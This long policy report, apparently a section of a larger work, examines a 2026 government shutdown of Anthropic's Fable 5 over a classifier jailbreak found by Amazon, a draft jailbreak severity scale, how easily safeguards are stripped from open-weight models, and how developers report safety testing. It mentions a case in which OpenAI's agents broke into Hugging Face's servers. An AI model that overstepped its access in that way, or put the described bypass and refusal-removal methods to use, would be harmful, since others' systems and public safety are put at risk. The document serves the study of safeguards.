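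The two sides also disagree about what happened on Friday, 12 June. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said that the government called at 1 p.m., allowed 90 minutes to take both models down and gave no details of the threat. According to David Sacks, a White House adviser cited in Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026), the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and acted reluctantly when he refused.

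The order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. It required government approval before any foreign national, including Anthropic's foreign employees, could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, even inside the United States. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had switched off both models for everyone.

Talks in Washington stalled the following week. On 26 June, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some trusted American organisations, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new classifier. In a letter quoted in The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on standards for releases and report malicious activity. CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's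 Fable, Mythos AI models* reports that he also said publicly that officials had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable 5.

### How serious was the bypass?

In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic argues that Amazon's technique gave attackers nothing new. It reports that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could also write the same exploit code, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smallest models. The company concludes that the technique allowed only routine defensive work.

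Independent security experts mostly agreed. Anthropic asked Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, to review Amazon's report. She concluded that defenders need a model to do exactly what Fable had done, and that any attempt to stop it would make the model less useful for defence (Kahn, 2026, *‘Fix this code’*). About 100 security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. They wrote that Mythos-class models were good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good".

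The government's case began with the capabilities of the model behind the safeguards. David Sacks said that Amazon had got past the guardrails that separate Fable from the unrestricted cyber capabilities of Mythos, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak*. New Kerala (2026) quotes his complaint that Anthropic had promoted Mythos as a "cyberweapon" and could hardly call a jailbreak of it minor. An official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they did not reach the level of Mythos. A source familiar with the government's thinking said that Anthropic had been "overly confident" and that a prompt fix or pause would have avoided the order.

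Anthropic judged the bypass by the results Amazon got, while the government judged it by what else it might produce. Anthropic has the better evidence on Amazon's actual results, since a flaw that Haiku 4.5 can exploit is no reason to recall Fable. But the flaws in Amazon's report were already known and fairly simple. A more important test would apply the same technique to software containing flaws that only Mythos can find. Anthropic says the technique did not expose the ability to find such flaws, but it does not describe a test like this. If the classifier allowed the request because it looked like maintenance, it might also have allowed it for code with flaws that are harder to find.

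The larger problem with the government's argument is that a jailbreak that gets one kind of answer out of a model does not unlock everything the model can do. Mythos is dangerous mainly because it can find several weaknesses and chain them into a complete attack, and Kahn notes that Amazon's technique did not unlock this ability. Anthropic argued at the time that if officials recalled every model with a narrow jailbreak, they would have to recall nearly all of them. AISI had broken every system it had tested by December 2025, which supports Anthropic's point.

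Officials may also have had other reasons. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable's launch. The administration had approved a list of 111 organisations for access to Mythos, and Anthropic then added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of ties to China. This could explain why the order also covered Mythos 5, even though Amazon's bypass affected only Fable's safeguards. Financial Express cites a Semafor report that officials suspected a China-linked group was already using the bypass. The evidence is unclear, and Anthropic said officials had never raised this suspicion.

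Anthropic reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's testing centre, tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If Anthropic's summary of CAISI's view is accurate, the government's own testers thought highly of the old safeguards, which the government had considered too weak to leave in service. The testers may have assessed how hard the whole system was to break, while other officials were worried about one way through it.

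Other people also said they had got past Fable 5's safeguards. In a short blog post, the security expert Bruce Schneier wrote that somebody had bypassed its cybersecurity restrictions "within days" (Schneier (2026), *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days*). Responding to such claims in general, Anthropic said that every jailbreak reported so far was minor and none was universal. Both statements can be true, since a restriction can fail without giving an attacker anything useful. Someone independent would need to compare the outputs with those of other models to settle the matter.

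### What the new classifier blocks

Anthropic calls Amazon's result a minor jailbreak because, in its view, the technique only reached into the safety margin of probably harmless requests. It had made this margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. An attacker who gets slightly into a wide margin still reaches only harmless material, so the margin also protects against small classifier errors. Anthropic distinguishes minor jailbreaks from narrow harmful ones, which get one dangerous kind of help, and from universal ones.

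After the relaunch, Anthropic published the categories that its cybersecurity classifiers use.

| Category | Examples | What Fable 5's classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Writing exploits, breaking into systems to test them, finding flaws that other models cannot | Block until the company can better identify legitimate users |
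| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models or tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
| Benign | Debugging, secure coding, repairing simple or known flaws | Allow, apart from errors |

Amazon's technique spans more than one row. Repairing known flaws is benign, and finding flaws that other models can find is low-risk, but writing an exploit is high-risk, and Anthropic intends to block it even when the flaw is public. The one exploit in Amazon's report therefore seems to have gone beyond the safety margin when judged by the type of task, even if it was harmless when judged by what other models can do. Anthropic's statement of 12 June mentioned only minor vulnerabilities, and the company disclosed the exploit code on 30 June.

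The overlap also explains why the fix made the model less useful to legitimate users. The new classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and Anthropic says that the rest yield too little detail to help an attacker. But a request to repair code looks much the same whether it comes from the code's owner or from an attacker looking for vulnerabilities. To block nearly all of the attackers' requests, the classifier has to block more of the owners' requests too, and Anthropic admits that it flags more harmless coding and debugging. If Moussouris meant that Anthropic could not block the technique, she was wrong, but she was right that blocking it would make the model worse for defenders.

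Ordinary programmers vastly outnumber attackers, so even a small rise in the share of harmless requests blocked by mistake affects many people. Suppose the model receives a million coding requests a day, and 100 of them use Amazon's technique for an attack. A classifier that blocks 99% of the attacks stops 99 a day. If it also blocks an extra 0.5% of the harmless requests, that adds about 5,000 blocked requests a day, or roughly 50 for every attack it stops.

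In this case the benefit of the new classifier was probably small as well. Fable sends a blocked request to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic says can find the same flaws and write the same exploit. If Opus answers, an attacker loses almost nothing. The classifier is worth its drawbacks mainly if the old gap would also have let someone reach abilities that only Fable has, and Anthropic's published tests don't show whether it would have.

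The 99% figure also applies to a fixed attack that the developer had studied, so it is weak evidence of how well the classifier would stop an adaptive attack.

A developer can narrow the margin again later. At launch, Anthropic told Axios that it was being "deliberately more conservative" and expected to block fewer harmless requests over time (Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026)). Within three months of the relaunch, it had relaxed some of its June safeguards. It loosened the biology classifiers in August, and in September it released Fable 5.1, which allows some searching for vulnerabilities that Fable 5 had blocked.

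### A scale for severity

Part of the trouble in June was that nobody had agreed on what makes a jailbreak serious. Anthropic has since drafted a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) through CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium) and CJS-3 (high) to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. An assessor scores the jailbreak on four axes and adds the scores to get a provisional level.

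| Axis | Question | Scores low when | Scores high when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does the jailbreak take an attacker beyond existing tools? | Other available tools can do the same | It greatly speeds up experts' work |
| Breadth | How many kinds of attack does it work for? | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets and tasks |
| Ease of weaponization | How much effort turns the technique into a working attack? | It takes skilled prompting and many tries | It works on the first or second try |
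| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker learn the technique? | It took months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is already public |

Capability gain matters most, because an assessor who scores it at zero rates the jailbreak CJS-0 without scoring the other axes. Capability gain also scores lower when only an expert could tell good output from bad, since the attacker still has to supply that expertise.

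Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. Anthropic assumes that no other tool could have found the flaw at that time, so jailbreaking a model to find it would have produced a large capability gain. If someone jailbreaks a model today and gets the same output, the gain is zero, because the flaw is well known and every scanner detects it.

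This is a sensible way to measure what a jailbreak adds, but it works better for software than for biology. Log4Shell is less dangerous now partly because defenders know about it and can repair their systems. If instructions for making a dangerous pathogen became public, a jailbreak that produced them would also score zero, even though the instructions would be as dangerous as before. Each leak would make the next one look less serious. The draft covers only cybersecurity, and a version for biology would need to record the absolute harm as well as the gain over other tools.

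On the draft scale, the argument about Amazon's technique is mainly about the first axis, capability gain. The technique was easy to use and, once newspapers had described it, easy to find. If Anthropic is right about the weaker models, the capability gain is zero and the result is CJS-0. If an assessor thought the technique might also reveal flaws no other model could find, the other axes would count and the level could rise considerably. With a shared scale, officials and the company would have seen exactly where they disagreed, but they couldn't have used it to decide who was right.

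The assessor also has to decide which tools count as widely available. A model that only vetted customers can use is hardly available to a criminal, and a hosted model with strong safeguards may refuse the same request. Anthropic's comparison included its own and competitors' models. It would be more convincing if an outside laboratory had repeated it.

Because the scores are added, a jailbreak that offers a large capability gain but is narrow, hard to use and secret could get a modest total, even though a single leak could make it easy to find overnight. Anthropic partly allows for such cases by treating the total as a minimum. Nobody may lower the resulting level, but an assessor may raise it if, for example, one output is severe in itself, no quick fix exists or the jailbreak becomes worse in combination with others. The ban on lowering the level guards against a company playing down its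 own problem after the scoring, but not against scores that are too low from the start.

### Evidence that only release can provide

Far more people try to break a model after launch than a developer can recruit to test it beforehand. If 10,000 users each spent an hour on it in the first week, they might put in more time than all the testers did before release, and some would try things that no tester had thought of. Amazon found its technique within two days.

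Anthropic says it wants its own staff and partners to find major jailbreaks before malicious people do. How often they succeed depends on who is searching. If 1,000 equally skilled people are looking for the same jailbreak and 900 of them would report it, there is a 90% chance that the first person to find it will report it. Bounties can raise the share of searchers who would report, and Anthropic opened a new programme for cybersecurity jailbreaks on HackerOne when Fable returned. It is also setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels day and night.

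After a report, the time for which attackers can use a jailbreak is

time until someone reports it + time to judge its severity + time to build and install a fix

A developer can measure the second and third terms from its own record, which makes them better evidence for a safety case than a guess about how long attackers will persist. For the most severe jailbreaks, Anthropic promises to start installing preliminary fixes as soon as it has confirmed the severity. About two and a half weeks passed between the order and Fable 5's relaunch, but that doesn't show how quickly Anthropic can respond, because much of the time was spent on negotiation and the model was offline.

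The first term is the hard one, because a jailbreak that fools the classifier doesn't trigger an alert. Stored conversations help, because once a company learns of a technique, it can search them for anyone who used it earlier, ban those users and, if necessary, alert the authorities. Anthropic keeps Fable data for 30 days for this reason. But a biological project may last for months, and the early conversations would be deleted before the company knew what to look for, unless it had already flagged them.

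Retention also has drawbacks for honest customers. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* warns businesses that safety monitoring is now closely linked to possible government access to their data. Anthropic admits that it loses customers' goodwill because of the policy. If companies with sensitive work move to a service that keeps no records, the developer also can no longer see how they use AI.

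Testing before release is still just as necessary. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* points out that testers who see a model only after launch can still find problems, but too late for the developer to change the safeguards before anyone relies on them. Earlier government testers had also worked with unfinished safeguards and non-public versions of the models.

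### When a patch comes too late

Even after attackers have saved the leaked details of a software flaw, the software's owners can often repair it, although many do so slowly. There is no similar remedy for dangerous biological instructions that a user has already copied.

How quickly the developer needs to respond depends on how the attacker works. In the earlier example, an attacker needed 60 answers and asked for two a day. If the developer closed the jailbreak after ten days, the attacker would have 20 answers and would have to find another way to get the remaining 40. But an attacker who suspected that the jailbreak might not last would ask all 60 questions on the first day and save the answers. Even a patch on day two would then come too late. A daily limit on sensitive questions per account would slow such an attacker down and give the developer time to respond.

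A patch would still limit the help available to a novice who had already saved instructions from the model. Novices in the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues struggled with practical problems they could not have foreseen. A novice could not learn from saved instructions why a particular experiment had failed, and would have to come back with new questions, which would give the developer another chance to notice. An expert who needed only one missing design would have no reason to return after getting it.

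The best first response to a newly found weakness therefore depends on whether the developer can undo the harm of waiting, and on how much it must switch off to be safe. Fable 5 already sends blocked requests to a weaker model, so Anthropic could have sent that model all requests that resembled Amazon's technique while it investigated. That would have annoyed many programmers, since much of their work involves repairing code, but it would have disrupted users much less than losing the whole model for over two weeks.

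This temporary step is easier to justify in biology, because biology questions make up a small part of what most people ask and any delay could let someone copy dangerous instructions. A developer that received a credible report of a serious biological jailbreak could send all biology questions to a weaker model within hours, keep access open for vetted scientists, and assess the severity afterwards. This would fail if the jailbreak hid the subject from the classifier. The developer would then have to take the model offline to be sure of stopping the jailbreak.

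## What are safeguards worth when open models have the same capability?

Anthropic could switch off Claude Fable 5 within hours because it controlled the computers the model ran on. The developer of an open-weight model can't do this once people have downloaded the weights, because they can run the model on their own machines. The developer also can't read their questions, close their accounts or install a better classifier. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, concludes that releasing a dangerous model with open weights creates a "persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

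The safeguards that remain are inside the model, and further training can remove most of them. Only one person has to do this, because the altered copy can then circulate. When a jailbreak for a hosted model leaks, the company can repair the classifier within weeks, but nobody can recall an altered model. In the earlier worked example, the share of attackers who get the model's full help would go from 10% to nearly 100% and stay there. The developer of an open-weight model therefore has to rely on the argument from inability and show that the model could do little harm even without its safeguards.

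Open release also benefits users, who can keep their data private, adapt the model and pay only for the computing. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes a case from 2026 in which OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Safeguards on leading closed models blocked Hugging Face's attempts to analyse the attack, so it used open-weight models to help investigate.

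### OpenAI's worst-case test

In August 2025, OpenAI released two open-weight models called gpt-oss. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* how the company tried to make the larger one as dangerous as possible before the release. They point out that other developers had estimated misuse risk from how often the released model refused unsafe prompts, which ignores what an attacker could turn it into. The attacker they consider has technical skill, good data and at least a million dollars' worth of computing, but could not build such a model from scratch.

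The team first trained gpt-oss to comply with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero without making the model less capable. They then trained one version further in biology, with a web browser, and another on hacking exercises. They compared the biology version with a version of OpenAI's closed model o3 that did not refuse requests, and with the open models DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking.

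The altered gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and lower on the other three. On tests run with SecureBio, it roughly matched o3 and scored three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1 with browsing. It was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. The version altered for hacking scored below o3, and neither model completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints.

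OpenAI had placed o3 below its "High" threshold. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the version of gpt-oss given extra training was also below it. On most of the biology tests, at least one other open model already scored about as well as gpt-oss did before that training. Both findings contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss.

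The comparison with other open models probably overstated how much gpt-oss added to what attackers already had. Only gpt-oss got the extra training, so the others could probably do more harm than their scores suggest. The estimate of what gpt-oss itself could do is less reliable. Wallace and colleagues admit that better data or tools might have brought out more capability, and attackers can keep trying as their tools improve. The margin was also thin, since o3 had already outscored most virologists on SecureBio's test and OpenAI had treated ChatGPT agent as High only the month before.

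A developer that compares its model only with those already available can also miss a gradual rise in danger. Suppose the best open model scores 50 on some test, a score of 60 marks serious danger, and each new release scores three points higher than the last. Every developer can truthfully say its model adds little, but the fourth release reaches 62. Wallace and colleagues give this warning themselves and want developers to consider absolute risk as well.

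### RAND's study of newer models

In 2026, a team at RAND, an American research organisation, tested several open-weight models for biological risk. Steph Guerra, who leads its work on AI and biotechnology, says the models' capabilities were "quite comparable" to those of frontier models. Removing their safeguards was easy and cheap, and she thinks many capable actors could do it. She adds that getting information from a model is only one small step towards an attack.

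Open and closed models probably differ more than "quite comparable" suggests. *BioStudyBench* (2026) had eight models analyse data from biomedical studies published after their training ended. On average, the four closed models passed 89% of the 25 tasks and the four open models passed 70%. The best open model, GLM 5.3, passed 81%, more than the weakest closed model but less than the other three. The tasks are few and harmless, so the results give only a rough idea of how far apart the models would be on dangerous work.

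Many attackers would not need to remove the safeguards. Even gpt-oss-120b, the most cautious open-weight model in BioTIER, answered more than half of the harmful prompts, and Marshall and colleagues found that GLM 5.2 refused only 33.4%. Few developers seem to test for the worst case. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) proposed four criteria for evaluations that account for the particular risks of open-weight models, and reviewed 37 model families released between January 2025 and April 2026. One family met all four criteria, and most met none.

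### Leaving the knowledge out

If attackers can undo refusals, a developer can try to keep the model from ever learning the dangerous material. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by training several models from scratch on different selections of text. A program flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list related to dangerous biology. The strictest filter removed every flagged document, a little over 8% of the main training data. A milder one used a classifier to restore some harmless documents in the last phase of training. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

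The filtered models did much worse on questions used as a proxy for knowledge of biological threats, and about as well as before on unrelated subjects. The team then trained them for another 10,000 steps (a step is one adjustment of the parameters) on about 300 million tokens of text related to the missing material, but they still knew much less about it than an unfiltered model. Earlier methods, which try to suppress knowledge after a model has learned it, had usually failed within a few hundred steps.

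O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not much in absolute terms. Each attack took about 17 hours on two chips, and an attacker could easily continue for longer. They expect good training material to be harder to get than computing time. The harmless questions and documents they used had cost other researchers over $200,000 to produce, and dangerous material would need rarer expertise. That might stop a novice but not a state programme, which already employs the experts.

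The models were also small, with 6.9 billion parameters, and not competitive even for their size. The team tested them with multiple-choice questions, which measure knowledge rather than the ability to help with a project. The filtered models' clearest weakness was that they could use the missing information when the team put it in the prompt. A second technique, which disrupts a model's processing of dangerous topics, mostly prevented this. But no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and put the information in the prompt.

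The researchers reply that anyone who can find the text to give the model can also read it themselves. This argument is persuasive for a single fact but weaker for a project that draws on dozens of technical papers, because a novice might not understand them or know which ones matter. Filtering seems most useful against dangerous knowledge that is hard to find, and least useful when the model mainly helps by explaining and combining public information.

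OpenAI's experience suggests that removing only some of the biology material from a model's training data achieves little. OpenAI roughly halved several biology datasets when it trained gpt-oss, but the model did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained without this reduction. A model that sees half of the documents on a subject may still learn most of what they have in common.

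Filtering has had mixed results in specialised biological models, which learn from genetic sequences instead of ordinary text. In *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) say it is unclear how well filtering works against determined attackers. Scale AI, which took part in the study, reports that dangerous knowledge can persist in a filtered model and that common techniques can recover it. The Frontier Model Forum expects capable AI systems to help people restore what developers filtered out, which would also reduce the expertise an attacker needs.

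### How long a closed model stays ahead

Since filtering is unlikely to keep every open model harmless, the value of a closed model's safeguards depends on how soon an open model can do the same things. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates this lag by combining many tests into a single capability index and checking how long ago the best closed model had the score that the best open model has now. AISI made a similar comparison for cybersecurity. On short tasks, the open model GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched Claude Opus 4.6, released that February. In simulated attacks on whole networks, GLM-5.2 only matched Opus 4.5, released in November 2025.

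| Estimate | Ability | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2025 | General | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| AISI, open models released January to September 2025 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |

The estimates don't show a clear trend. Epoch's estimate of the general lag grew slightly while AISI's estimate shrank, and Epoch's later estimate for cybersecurity is at the upper end of AISI's range. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI, objects that such comparisons use simple, standardised setups instead of the software that developers train their models to work in. The estimates also describe past lags, and AISI warns that its figure does not predict how soon open models will match the large jump in hacking ability that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5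 made in April 2026. Kimi K3, a later open model, outperformed GLM-5.2, but The Decoder reports that it was still well behind the leading American models on offensive tasks.

None of these figures measures dangerous biology, and AISI says its results do not carry over to other abilities. Claude Mythos 5.1 dates from September 2026, so if the lag in biology were also four to seven months, an open model would match it between January and April 2027. Anyone could then get help with known weapons at the level Anthropic calls CB-1, however good Anthropic's classifiers were.

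### What a few months are worth

Strong safeguards on a closed model therefore delay misuse by roughly the length of the lag. Suppose, as before, that a model would add one successful attack a year without safeguards and 0.1 with them. If an open model catches up after six months, the safeguards prevent about 0.45 attacks in that period and hardly any afterwards. With a four-month lag, they prevent about 0.3. They prevent fewer if attackers can already use a poorly guarded closed model with similar abilities.

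The lag also limits what a better safeguard can achieve. In the earlier timing example, an attacker needed 30 days of work with an unguarded model and another 90 to get past the safeguards. If the developer raised the 90 days to two years, the attacker could wait six months for an open model and finish 30 days later. Waiting takes no effort, so fewer attackers would give up than if they had to spend those six months looking for jailbreaks.

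SecureBio concludes that even the most robust safeguards offer little practical security if highly capable and permissive open models are available. However, each new closed model can do things that no open model can yet do, and its safeguards delay public access to those abilities. Some people go further than SecureBio and call closed safeguards futile, which is nearly right only for abilities that open models already have. If every closed developer maintained strong safeguards, attackers would always be limited to roughly what the best models could do several months earlier.

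The delay before open models catch up is most valuable if defenders use it to prepare. In cybersecurity, they can use the best closed models to find and repair flaws before attackers can exploit them with open models, and AISI recommends treating the delay as preparation time. In biology, a few months is rarely enough. If a defence takes three years to build and the delay is six months, work has to start two and a half years before any model has the dangerous capability.

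A company that hosts its model can also detect misuse. Anthropic learned about the scientist who was proposing changes to chikungunya virus because the conversations took place on its system. If the scientist had used an open model at home, no AI company would have seen the conversations. This benefit shrinks as attackers learn to avoid hosted models, but not every attacker will be careful enough to avoid them.

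The futility argument is also dangerous because closed and open developers can both use it. A closed developer can justify weaker safeguards by pointing to open models, and an open developer can justify a release by pointing to what people already get from closed ones. Each decision makes the next look harmless, much as published leaks would lower the scores on Anthropic's severity scale, so at some point somebody has to ask whether the total risk is acceptable.

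### Defences outside the model

In August 2026, RAND published a strategy of nine measures against biological attacks that use AI. Guerra groups them into four lines of defence. The last column of the table below covers the case of an attacker who runs an open model privately.

| Line of defence | Examples | Against a private open model |
|---|---|---|
| Limit access to dangerous information and AI tools | Model safeguards, vetted access | Mostly fails, unless the model never learned the material |
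| Limit access to materials | Screening orders for synthetic DNA and checking customers | Still works |
| Detect misuse early | Monitoring how people use models, sharing warning signs | Loses the conversations, but suppliers may still notice odd orders |
| Respond and find the culprit | Early warning of outbreaks, rapid response, attribution | Still works |

Guerra also told Axios (*A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*, 2026) that she would reserve the most easily misused biological datasets for legitimate scientists. This would make it harder to train a dangerous model, though it could slow research.

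Controls on materials, unlike model safeguards, also stop people who don't use AI. In the worked example, 100 attackers a year would succeed twice with full help from an open model and once without any AI. If DNA screening stopped half of them whatever model they used, the expected number of successes would fall from two to one. A perfect safeguard on every model would achieve the same reduction. This assumes that AI does not help attackers evade the screening, which Microsoft's work with altered sequences gives some reason to doubt.

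Screening is far from that good today. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, calls screening a major gap because American rules improve it for federally funded research but do not bind every company that sells DNA. It adds that attackers can split an order between suppliers.

The best mix also depends on the attacker. RAND thinks cutting off materials and information may be enough to stop a lone person with little money or skill. A state programme can make its own materials and train its own models, so fear of being identified and retaliated against may do more to deter it. Several of the nine measures are much less effective if the United States adopts them alone, and some will take years to build.

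## Who decides that safeguards are good enough?

A developer that hosts its own model usually decides for itself whether the safeguards are good enough. Government testers may see the model before release, and some laws require the company to explain its decision, but few outsiders can overrule that decision.

### The companies' own rules

The leading developers have published the rules they follow. The table below draws on OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025 version), and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (rewritten in February 2026).

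| Developer | When safeguards are sufficient | Who decides | If they fall short |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | They "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | Company leaders, with advice from a Safety Advisory Group and oversight by a board committee | No release of a model at the High level. At Critical, no further development until OpenAI has specified suitable safeguards |
| Google DeepMind | The safety case for the model is adequate | A corporate governance body | No general release |
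| Anthropic | The company judges the remaining risk acceptable, and explains why in its risk reports | The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer | A pause in development only if Anthropic has a significant lead over competitors |

None of these tests sets a numerical limit on the risk that the company will accept. The online forum critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* says it is "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice".

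The meaning of "severe" also varies, even within one company. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet Californian and European rules, covers incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A chemical attack that killed 200 people would therefore meet the threshold in the *Frontier Governance Framework* but not the one in the *Preparedness Framework*, although OpenAI says its safeguards also address lesser harms.

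OpenAI had to apply its strictest rule in August 2026, when it could not rule out that its new model Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. It paused work on Astra that did not meet its tightened security requirements and planned to ask government agencies and independent organisations to evaluate the model, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that OpenAI also paused some training for two weeks and began rewriting the framework. In September, OpenAI classed Astra as Critical and began releasing it two days later. The 2025 rules allowed this if OpenAI had by then specified the safeguards a Critical model needed, but OpenAI itself judged whether it had.

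### When competitors do less

By 2025, all three companies had reserved the right to do less if their competitors did. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI might release a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. Under the clause, which Stein-Perlman quotes, OpenAI must rigorously confirm what the rival has done, judge that following it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. Google DeepMind wrote that whether it adopted its own measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. Anthropic wrote that it might lower its safeguards if a less careful company passed the same threshold, because its own contribution to the risk would then be small. In that case it would acknowledge the overall danger and urge the US government to act.

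In February 2026, Anthropic narrowed its promise to pause development whenever it could not put adequate safeguards in place. Under the new policy, the company would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

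That argument has some merit. If Anthropic paused for six months and its customers moved to a company with worse safeguards, the pause could increase the risk of misuse. But the leading companies are often close together, so the new condition for a pause may seldom be met, and Anthropic decides whether it is met. The old promise also gave the company a reason to finish its safeguards on time, and a conditional promise gives it a weaker reason. Stein-Perlman had predicted in 2025 that developers would probably abandon their costlier plans for protecting models against theft, since their own policies allowed it.

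Developers evidently still pause when they are worried enough, so Transformer's headline about the change, "The end of voluntary pauses", was premature. OpenAI paused that summer, and in November its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) confirmed that the company had also held back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. But these pauses followed the break-in at Hugging Face, and OpenAI chose when to stop and when to resume.

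### What the published evidence leaves out

Readers can check these decisions only against what the companies publish. When Stein-Perlman reviewed the evidence in 2025, he thought that some companies' safeguards seemed adequate if switched on, but he could not tell whether they were on all the time. Google DeepMind did not specify in its report that its classifiers blocked dangerous answers. xAI reported that its model refused almost all harmful requests, but he found that the model answered direct requests about making sarin. He acknowledged that xAI might have made its filters narrow on purpose. The company had not published what the filters were meant to block, so outsiders could not tell whether they had failed or were working as intended.

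Later documents fill some of these gaps. Anthropic's 2026 system cards explain which capability threshold each model has reached. MCNAIR reviewed one of those judgments from outside, but its comments concerned how Anthropic measured the model's abilities. OpenAI now uses safety cases and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before it goes to customers. However, several of the protections OpenAI describes, such as cutting training computers off from the internet, guard against the model's own actions and would not stop a user with a jailbreak. The public learned of the US government testers' favourable opinion of Fable 5's safeguards through Anthropic's summary. Stein-Perlman's criticism still seems largely fair, because a reader of these documents cannot follow the argument from a red-team result to an acceptable number of attacks.

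Researchers have studied the reporting of capability tests more systematically. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) consulted 23 experts and proposed a checklist for how developers should report chemical and biological benchmarks. Under the checklist, developers should state, for example, how many questions a test had, which version of the model took it, which safeguards were on, and how human experts scored. If a detail is too dangerous to publish, the developer should show it to an independent third party, who then publicly confirms that it is satisfactory.

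In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied the checklist to the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The o3 report at least partly met 11 of 20 relevant criteria for one test and 8 of 22 for another. For their best-documented tests, the Claude report met 11 of 23 and the Gemini report met 5 of 19.

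Some of the omissions could easily mislead readers. OpenAI gave o3 an easier version of SecureBio's virology test, in which each question had a single correct answer, and both o3 and the older o1 scored 59%. SecureBio later measured 44% for o3 and 35% for o1 on the standard version, an improvement the easier test had hidden. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added human scores, the model beat experts on three of six tests and was plausibly level with them on the others, though the experts had taken the harder version of the virology test. Anthropic reported results from a private test of 33 questions on biological weapons without showing an example, so readers could not tell whether it tested simple facts or planning.

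All three reports failed to meet the same seven criteria. The most important one requires the developer to state what results would have led it to a different conclusion. A developer that never specifies this can describe almost any score as consistent with its decision to release.

The three reports came out before the checklist, so the companies could not have followed it. Reed and colleagues also think reporting has become more detailed over time. All three graders helped write the checklist, and reasonable people could grade some items differently, but the graders gave each company a chance to object before settling the grades.

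STREAM also leaves out the subject that matters most here. It covers benchmarks of what a model can do and excludes red-teaming, so a report could satisfy every item without revealing how well the safeguards work. GovAI has since recommended a standard form for reporting how easily people can bypass safeguards. To be as useful as STREAM, such a form would need to record:

- the versions of the model and classifiers that the testers attacked;
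- the number of testers, their skills, their hours and what they knew about the defences;
- what counted as a successful attack, and how many attacks succeeded;
- how many harmless requests from working scientists the same safeguards blocked;
- what result would have stopped the release.

The last item would have to be in writing before the tests began, as AISI's principles already require for the developer's requirements.

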